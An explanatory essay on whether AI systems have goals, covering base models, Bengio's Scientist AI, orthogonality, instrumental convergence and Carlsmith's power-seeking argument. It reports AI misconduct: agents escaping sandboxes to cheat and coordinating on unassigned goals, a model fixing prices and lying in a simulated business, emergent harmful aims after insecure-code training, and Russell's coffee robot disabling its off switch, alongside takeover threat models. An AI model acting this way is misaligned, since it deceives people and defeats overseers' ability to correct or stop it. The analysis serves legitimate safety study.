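There is a good argument that a limited domain does protect people. An agent can only plan for outcomes that its model of the world includes. AlphaZero's model contains only board positions, so it can't choose a move to earn money or to stop somebody from switching it off. In the notation above, Q doesn't contain u, so the agent has no reason to steer u in any particular direction. An agent that models people, money and its own off switch could have such a reason.

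The argument works for deliberate harm but not for side effects, such as the warehouse robot hurting the painter or the fund's program helping to crash the market. In those cases a larger domain would have made the system safer. A robot that models people can avoid them, and a selling program that models prices can slow down when they fall. But the same knowledge of people that helps an agent avoid hurting them would also help it deceive them if deception served its goals. Whether a developer should add people to a system's model therefore depends on which kind of harm is more likely.

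Training can also produce behaviour that exploits something the system doesn't model. In Bostrom's example, an evolutionary search designed a circuit that turned out to be a radio receiver. Nothing in the search represented radio, but it tested its designs in a real room, so stray signals could affect which ones it kept. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from simulated games, in which nothing outside the board could affect the result. A system that learns from live feedback is more like the circuit. If angry users click on more posts, a recommendation program trained on clicks may learn to show posts that make people angry without having any concept of anger.

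The protection also requires the system's abilities to be limited to the domain. Stockfish can only play chess, whereas a general language model instructed to discuss only chess still has its other abilities.

### When each kind of limit fails

A limited action space protects people only until somebody widens it. ChatGPT could only display text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let the system browse the web, run code and use services such as the grocery company Instacart. The model didn't need to learn anything new for its output to have direct effects. Earlier tests for harmful text would have been poor evidence about what it might do with a shopping account.

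The action space can widen in practice without any change to the software, as it would at the hospital if radiologists approved the AI's findings without reading them.

A limit can also exist without anything to enforce it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second if they grew steadily. An automatic limit could have stopped the software within about a second.

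A limited domain can also fail in other ways. The world can change while the system's model of it stays the same, as when the fund's program met a market with too few buyers. Developers can also extend the domain after release, and then they need new evidence that the system still works. Waymo has added airports and a new city, Atlanta, and Waymo (2026) reports that its safety record held up. It reports no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. This is weak evidence, because cars only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time. The evidence for injuries of any severity is much stronger, because Waymo's cars had about five such crashes and human drivers would have had around 35.

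## Whether a general predictor is an agent

Stockfish and Waymo's cars pursue goals within a narrow domain. The reverse would be a system that knew something about almost everything but pursued no goals. Many people find such a system hard to imagine, probably because the only broadly able minds they have met belong to people, who have goals. They then infer that any general and capable system must have goals too. Base models are a good test of that inference because developers have trained them only to predict text. They are general and fairly capable, but it is not easy to identify a goal in them.

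### What a base model learns

A language model in training goes through a document one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty at each step is

loss = −log₂ q(x)

where x is the token that really comes next and q(x) is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% costs one bit, 25% costs two bits and 1% costs 6.6 bits. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If a phrase continues with "rain" in 70% of documents, the model does best by giving "rain" 70%, and any other number costs more in the long run.

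The model's outputs can't change the text it is trained to predict, because somebody wrote that text before training started. Training therefore can't reward a prediction for its effects. AlphaZero's training could reward a move for its effects, because each move changed the rest of the game and the result was used to update the weights.

Predicting text well takes a wide range of abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without knowing how to multiply. Predicting text also takes some understanding of people. In a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he gives her a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job.

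To write this, the model must represent what David wants, but the goal belongs to David, just as a murderer's goal in a detective novel belongs to the character. The model produces the lukewarm reference because that text is likely to come next. Nothing in its training gave it the goal of making Linda fail.

The difference is clearer in code. According to Marks and colleagues, base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most likely continuation. An agent trying to produce working software would write the best code it could, whereas a predictor matches the quality of the file it is continuing.

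### From predictor to assistant

A prompt can turn a base model into a rough assistant without changing its weights. In 2021, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, and the model continued in the same style. It became much more useful but was still predicting text, so greater usefulness is not in itself evidence of a new goal.

Instruction training changes a model's weights, but better answers afterwards are evidence only that the model has become more useful. Evidence of a change in goals has to come from other behaviour, such as cases where the trained model gives up accuracy to bring about an outcome.

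Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle if it lands heads or ask it for a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, some of which put the harmless task on tails, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model stayed near 50%.

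For a fair coin, a forecast of 50% has an average log loss of one bit. A forecast of 88% heads and 1% tails has an average loss of about 3.4 bits, so instruction training made the model a worse predictor here and shifted its forecast towards the outcome the assistant would prefer. This is far from planning, because writing "heads" doesn't affect any coin. The model may also have learned to avoid text that leads towards poisoning people, which would be more like a content filter than a preference about the future.

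Other changes are easier to mistake for goals. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that after this further training, models can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, while base models can't. This ability would help a system carry out a long plan, but having it doesn't mean the system has one.

There is also evidence that the assistant's goals don't extend far beyond the conversation. When Marks and colleagues left the usual conversation formatting off a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as a line from a programming notebook's data file and wrote the rest of the file.

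But the assistant's character can change in ways nobody intended. Researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, and the models began to express a desire to harm humans. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for flawed code. In GPT-4o, an internal pattern that strongly controlled the effect was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues conclude that further training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can already write.

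### Multi-step training and scaffolds

Training on human ratings already rewards a model for its effect on the rater, and one result is flattery. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks goes further by rewarding the outcome of a whole series of actions, such as a program that passes its tests.

A higher score on such tasks could mean that the model pursues the goal more persistently, or only that it has become better at the individual steps. It is also unclear how much new ability this training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that training mostly brings out existing abilities. They cite another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

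Choices that sacrifice something else for a goal are better evidence of agency. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profit in a simulated business, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. But the instructions supplied the goal, and without a base model in the same simulation, we can't tell which stage of training produced the behavior. A better experiment would run the base model, the instruction-trained model and the task-trained model in the same scaffold, control for differences in skill, and test which models kept pursuing the goal when they met obstacles.

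Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Such goals are harder to attribute to the agents' instructions.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where a model's goals, if it has any, would be located. On the "operating-system" view, the model only simulates characters, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, in which the model has alien goals and plays the assistant for its own reasons. As an intermediate case, they imagine a company that rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a particular user talking, so the system as a whole would pursue engagement even though none of its characters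 cared about it.

*The persona selection model* leaves open which view is right. Its account predicted assistants' behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as before, despite a large increase in reinforcement learning that year. One commenter on the forum version worried that this could change once developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for predicting text.

A scaffold can add agency to a language model without further training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a program can write a goal into an untuned model's input at every turn and carry out the model's prediction of what a person with that goal would write next. Changing the written goal redirects the system without changing the model's weights. A scaffold that only fetches web pages for a single answer makes the model more useful but adds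 hardly any goal pursuit.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, thinks developers should stop at prediction. The 2025 paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", which is roughly what action space means here. They argue that an AI needs all of these to escape human control, so a developer could keep the intelligence and remove the rest. (Their "agency" therefore includes a good deal of capability.)

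Under one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased has no such preference if it learns only to match the evidence. It acquires one if its developers count each missed disease as two errors during training.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weights each by how well it fits and how short it is, much as Solomonoff induction does. An inference machine then answers a question X by averaging over the theories T:

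P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) · P(Y | X, T)

Suppose a theory with a 70% weight gives a new drug a 1% chance of causing liver damage, and a rival theory with a 30% weight gives it a 40% chance. The combined prediction is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%. A system that used only the more heavily weighted theory would predict 1%.

Neither part needs a goal to do this. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the initial weights, so an ideal inference machine cannot bias its answers towards a particular result. Bengio and colleagues also think that hidden goals would be at a disadvantage. Because the weighting favours short theories, ten bits of concealed instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and planning a takeover would use up computation that the network needs for its predictions. But a real network only approximates the ideal, and hidden goals could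 influence its answers through its errors. Bengio and colleagues accept this and propose further safeguards.

Scientist AI also differs from a base model in what it predicts. A base model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as an observation, and "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation for it.

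### LawZero's work up to late 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build this kind of AI (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Its main publication since then, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), makes a safety argument that requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which nobody rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Even choosing between two versions by their accuracy after release would break this rule, because a forecast can become accurate by bringing about what it predicts.

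They then derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind a safety filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The definition of R groups the possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

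They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that are consistent with each other, and random errors rarely are. The case for a small C is weaker. Consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous behaviour, but a feature that improves prediction could happen to come with it. The paper gives reasons to expect C to be small, but it assumes a limit on C.

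LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That can only apply to the danger of hidden goals, because a more accurate predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack, and the safety argument explicitly excludes misuse.

Much of the system had not yet been built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but gives no finished algorithm. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components at scale. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could often identify which sentence they had been processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity.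 This ability might help a model detect that it is in training.

### Objections to a predictor without goals

One objection is that useful prediction requires choosing which experiments to run, which looks like pursuing a goal. But the choice can be mechanical, because ordinary code can use the predictor's answers to calculate how much information each experiment would yield on average, then show a scientist the list. For example, if two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would settle which is true yields one bit, while one in which each theory has an 80% chance of producing the result it favours yields about 0.28 bits.

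If the code also runs the best experiment and repeats the process, the whole system is pursuing information. It might then tamper with the source of the information, so Bengio and colleagues suggest ruling out in advance any experiment that would do so. The objection has more force against the Explainer, a learned component of the 2026 design, because it chooses which considerations to suggest for each question. The designers reply that they train it on fixed data and that the predictor checks every statement it proposes.

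A related objection is that adding one loop to a predictor makes an agent, and Bengio and colleagues agree. They describe a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. AIXI adds action to a predictor in roughly the same way. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous answers. But the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, and LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

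So "Scientist AI has no goals" is a claim about a component. That still matters, because people can read and delete a goal written into a loop, but not one stored in billions of weights.

Critics also argue that models learn agency from text written by agents. There is decent evidence that they learn traits from it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that assistants absorb traits from the fictional characters they resemble. For example, if helpful characters in the training stories mention crows in response to some trigger, the assistant may do the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the related hypothesis that an assistant inherits its values from fragments of many writers' characters. Marks and colleagues report that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a base model's training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. They also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning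 with a remark about its secret goal, and it supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

Most of this evidence comes from assistants, after further training had picked out a character. It shows that a base model contains material for agents, but not that the model is itself an agent. The 2026 paper shares the critics' concern about ordinary language models, which is why it insists on separating claims from facts. It assumes that a system would maintain that separation in politics or history, where hardly any of the data are direct measurements, and says this assumption needs testing.

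Finally, an answer can influence the world without any loop. If a trusted system forecasts a 2% chance that a bank will collapse, depositors stay calm and the bank probably survives, but if it forecasts 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy can't determine which one the system should give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and the 2026 paper leaves the choice to separate code with explicit rules. Somebody still has to write those rules, and in the bank example they amount to a goal.

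### General agents and world models

There is a mathematical link between agency and prediction, but it runs in one direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with a limited number of states, all of them visible to it, and rules that never change. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices for different goals can work out P, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

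√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 10 percentage points when n is 51 and about one point when n is 5,001. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks must have learned accurately how its environment works.

The method relies on either-or goals. For example, a robot might be asked to make a sticking door open either at most three times in ten pushes or more than three times. Its first move commits it to one of these options, and a competent robot picks the likelier one. Researchers can then estimate how often the door opens by raising the cut-off until the robot switches options.

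Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. Long goals are essential because an agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve on its next step need not have learned these probabilities.

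The theorem's proof starts from an agent's competent choices, and a world model by itself makes no choices. So the proof doesn't support the converse, that a system with an accurate world model is a general agent.

| Known | Can be worked out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | The agent's choices | Planning |
| World model and the agent's choices | Its goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
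| The agent's choices and its goals | The world model | Richens and colleagues' theorem |

A world model on its own appears in none of these rows. A railway timetable lists every connection in the country, but a passenger has to choose the destination. AIFS predicts the weather very well but has no preference about it.

The table does offer some support for the objection about loops. With an accurate model and a clear goal, planning can find good actions without any new data, so a developer who has the model has done much of the work of building an agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extends the result to environments that the agent can see only in part, but the inference still goes from agents to models.

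### Passive or full of agency

People who agree on the facts about language models can still disagree about their agency. One forum commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* was surprised that these models seemed so intelligent yet tried to do so little. The commenter wrote that they use tools when people provide them but show no drive to change the world: "They react to stimuli, then go silent again." According to the commenter, AI safety theorists had never predicted this.

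Another replied that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". They learn from text that agents wrote, produce plans without being asked and can control robots without extra training. In June 2020, somebody took only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Companies kept adding tools because agents are more useful.

People who argue that a general predictor is not an agent rely mainly on what a model does when nobody prompts it. Inactivity shows that the model has little autonomy, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks agency, because Stockfish also does nothing until it is its turn to move. Similarly, a leading model of late 2026 may work for hours on a software project and then do nothing once the scaffold stops calling it.

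The other side relies on what the models wrote and on what people did with them. Plans in the text are weak evidence too, since a base model will write David's scheme against Linda without having a scheme of its own. The robots and the command line show that somebody can turn a predictor into an agent by adding very little. Neither commenter gave an example of a model that kept pursuing a goal its prompt hadn't supplied, even when this made it do worse at its task. The coin test comes closer to such an example than anything in the thread, and the base model showed no preference in it.

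## How arguments about loss of control use the word "intelligence"

Someone who accepts that a base model has no goals may still expect a far more intelligent system to have dangerous ones. The best-known argument for this concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out as two premises and a conclusion:

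1. AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

The premise about control grew out of a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The premise about goals is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

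### The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. For example, a superintelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

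Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately left out anything like wisdom. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom pointed out that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

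Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that counts grains of sand and an AI that calculates digits of pi would both do better with more computers, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off. Either could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

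Bostrom also described cases where these reasons weaken. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may have to give up too much to acquire extra resources. But even an AI with a modest goal, such as making only 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check again that there really are 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

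Müller and Cannon's two premises don't include instrumental convergence, although the conclusion needs something like it. An uncontrollable AI whose goal was to count sand would threaten people only if that goal gave it a reason to interfere with them.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if we read them charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the premise about control it means general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually all domains. In the premise about goals it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal it has been given. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

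They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count sand could wonder whether it was worthwhile, so a system better than people at almost everything should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero is superhuman at reaching its goal and threatens nobody. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it would play better with more electricity and computing power, and that it must survive to play at all. Müller and Cannon object that the computer would have to step outside chess to consider any of this. They regard moving between narrower and wider views of a problem as part of general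 intelligence. A foot soldier looks for ways to carry out an order, whereas a general must keep reassessing what the problem is as the battle changes.

Müller and Cannon's main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, it can work out that bribing its opponent would help, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

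They consider two ways to repair the argument. Perhaps no goal is better than any other, so AlphaGo+++ has nothing to discover, or perhaps it could discover the right goal but lack the motivation to pursue it. They think both repairs need a defence that they haven't received. They also admit that they may be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage even if the argument fails.

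### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He starts with four ways Müller and Cannon raised in which a superintelligent AI might keep a harmful goal.

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence has every mental ability that people have |
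| It can reflect on them but doesn't | Perhaps, and this may depend on its design |
| It reflects on them but keeps them | Yes, almost always |
| It changes them but doesn't act on the new ones | No, because an AI's goals are simply whatever it acts to achieve |

He expects an AI to keep its goals because it can judge other goals only by the ones it already has. Suppose an AI with the goal of making paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its present goal would nearly always lead to more. An exception would be if a more powerful AI promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refused. Switching would then produce more paperclips, so it would switch.

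Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by noting that an "accessible" statement could be one an agent can consider or one it would accept. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. Whether it would accept the statement depends on whether the statement is true, since a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that the statement is true without changing its behavior, because its goal is to win at Go.

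He accepts that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even then, people might not be safe, because if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a moral AI might turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to maximize pleasure.

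There are also possibilities between "almost any goal is stable" and "all intelligent agents end up moral". Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, suggested to Häggström that an AI's goals might drift towards one of several stable end points. Developers would then have to find out which end points are safe and start the AI near one of them.

Häggström concludes that uncertainty about moral realism lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If q is the probability that the Tall Order is true, r is the chance of catastrophe if it is false, and a moral AI would be harmless, then

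risk = (1 − q) · r

With q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the risk is 7%. But the value of r does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. Häggström's own estimate, roughly 10% over the next hundred years, is based on a book-length argument he makes elsewhere.

### Which steps survive

The distinction between considering a moral statement and acting on it holds up well. A system could write a good essay on ethics without the essay affecting what it does. AIXI, the ideal agent built from a Solomonoff predictor, would predict every argument a moral philosopher might make and still choose its actions only for reward. Armstrong uses AIXI in the abstract of *Arguing orthogonality published form* as one proof that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

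Müller and Cannon count AIXI as merely instrumental because it can't revise its goal. But no agent could be more general by Legg and Hutter's measure, so generality is compatible with a fixed goal, at least in theory, since nobody can build AIXI. Müller and Cannon's army example also supports Häggström more than it supports them, because a commander who gives up a battle to win the war changes an intermediate goal without asking whether the war is worth winning.

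Häggström's argument that an AI would keep its goals is weaker, because it assumes one clear final goal by which the AI judges everything else. People don't have such a goal, and it isn't obvious that language models do. Training models to write insecure code changed the aims they expressed, without the models having to approve the change. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip AI couldn't recognize a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its goal, which makes goals stable by definition. He later conceded that this is somewhat circular.

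That concession is not enough for Müller and Cannon's argument, which requires goals to change for the better. An AI that often reconsidered its goals could just as well drift from harmless ones to harmful ones.

Häggström also goes too far in suggesting that all intelligence is instrumental. A Solomonoff predictor's knowledge could serve any goal, but the predictor has no goal. If we define intelligence as skill in serving a goal, every intelligent system becomes an agent by definition, and people who warn about loss of control no longer have to show that anyone will build an agent. Müller and Cannon are right that skill at pursuing a goal in one domain doesn't bring knowledge of the world outside that domain. Häggström assumes a system that already has this knowledge.

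### The premises without the word "intelligence"

Replacing "intelligent" with "general", "capable" and "goal-pursuing" splits each premise into several claims.

| Premise | Rewritten version | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A general system more capable than people at most tasks is a realistic prospect | High, given the leading models of late 2026 |
| Control | People would lose control of such a system even if it pursued no goals | Low, since it would have no reason to resist correction, though people could misuse it or rely on it too much |
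| Control | People might lose control of such a system if it also pursued goals | Fairly high, if its goals conflict with theirs and it can act on much of the world |
| Goals | A narrow, capable, goal-pursuing system can have any goal within its domain | Very high, since a programmer can make a chess program try to lose |
| Goals | A general, capable, goal-pursuing system can have almost any final goal | Fairly high, though Müller and Cannon doubt it |
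| Goals | Every general and capable system has some goal | Low, since an ideal predictor has none |

The argument becomes valid if every premise is about a system that is general, capable and goal-pursuing, and if instrumental convergence is added as a premise. Müller and Cannon could still reject the claim that such a system can have almost any goal, but they would be disputing a premise rather than showing that "intelligence" changes meaning between premises. The repaired argument has a weaker conclusion, that a catastrophe is possible if people build such a system. It leaves open whether they will build one and which goals it would have.

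### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hardly uses the word "intelligence" in its main argument, which concerns systems that meet three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion | A robot vacuum |
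| Agentic planning | Makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world | A thermostat |
| Strategic awareness | Its model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people | AlphaGo, whose model covers only the Go board |

Generality is not one of the conditions. A system needs advanced capability at only some tasks, possibly only hacking and persuasion. Strategic awareness covers the part of generality that matters to the argument, which is knowing about such things as off switches and computing power. This addresses Müller and Cannon's question about how a game-playing program could become a danger. AlphaGo plans very well but lacks strategic awareness.

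Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all about the period up to 2070. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet the conditions, and (2) there are strong incentives to do so. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. (4) Some of the systems in use then seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power, and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%, which implies roughly 8% for the other five if the first holds. A year later he raised the total to more than 10%. He describes these figures as rough and unstable.

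Carlsmith's argument removes the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found, because every step concerns the same kind of system. It also replaces "any goal is possible" with a claim about how hard it is to get the goals right, which evidence can support or undermine. Carlsmith also argues explicitly for the link from capability to agency. He gives three reasons to expect planning systems: planning is useful, it may be the most efficient route to other abilities with existing techniques, and it may appear as a by-product of sophistication. Against this, he notes that tasks such as translation don't seem to need planning, that specialized systems may need less of it, and that the danger might deter developers.

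"Agentic planning" remains somewhat vague, because Carlsmith includes any system whose behavior is close enough to planning for the same predictions to work. He lists muddled concepts of this kind among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He couldn't say whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, weighs long-term consequences or has only learned strategies that work. The same question applies to KataGo without its search. The term "advanced capability" can also lead readers to assume agency without noticing, because outperforming the best military strategists sounds as if it requires trying to win. Carlsmith guards against this by excluding systems that only write plans. A model that drafts a brilliant campaign on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to advance its own objective.

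### The opposite mistake

Some critics of the loss-of-control argument correctly point out that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to dominate, and conclude from this that AI systems won't try to take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the point in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. Human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, he argues, and a system that people design needn't have that desire.

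The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same argument a year later in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI never went through the evolution that gave animals a survival instinct. They also wrote that orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and that female orangutans don't seek dominance.

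This shows that capability doesn't imply a motive, which corrects the picture in films about robot uprisings. But the orthogonality thesis also implies this. Bostrom had written in 2012 that an artificial mind need not care about the things that evolved creatures care about. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and Bostrom's concern starts from that same claim.

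Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in an online debate, part of which Parlons Futur reproduces, by describing a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its chance of success is then

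0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.95 if it disables the switch.

A robot that only maximizes its chance of success disables its off switch. Its developers could subtract a penalty for doing so, and any penalty above 0.095 would change its choice. The robot also has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. Both are good reasons not to worry about this robot. But the penalty covers only behaviour the developers thought of, and the robot might get the same benefit without a penalty by locking the kitchen door. A system whose goals last for years also has a reason to stay on for years.

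Russell's reply assumes the robot is an agent whose model of the world includes its off switch, so it doesn't apply to AlphaFold or Stockfish. Pinker, Zador and LeCun are therefore right about capability on its own. But they don't settle what happens when developers train a general system to complete long tasks, as the developers of the leading models now do.

Pinker also uses "intelligence" in two ways. He dismisses the fear that robots will want power by saying that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence. He dismisses the fear that an AI will turn everything into paperclips by saying that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and so is understanding what a speaker really wants. These claims are in tension. If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI could understand perfectly that its owner didn't want the house turned into paperclips and do it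 anyway. Pinker has a stronger case on understanding alone, since modern language models rarely take everyday requests as literally as the robots in his examples do.

LeCun's more recent arguments depend on other properties. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he remains unworried. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, he blames recent cases of rogue AI agents on leaks in their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to stop programs from affecting anything outside them. A leak explains how an agent could get out, which is a matter of its action space, but not why it looked for a way out.

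At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Park, 2026). This is a claim about capability, so better models would weaken it, and it would have to be checked again with each new generation. The 2019 argument about evolution was supposed to hold however capable AI became.

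### From "possible" to "likely"

Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis is easy to mistake for a claim about probability because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Readers who take it that way may conclude that an AI's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. Some go further and imagine its goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Catastrophe then looks almost certain, because hardly any of those goals would let people survive.

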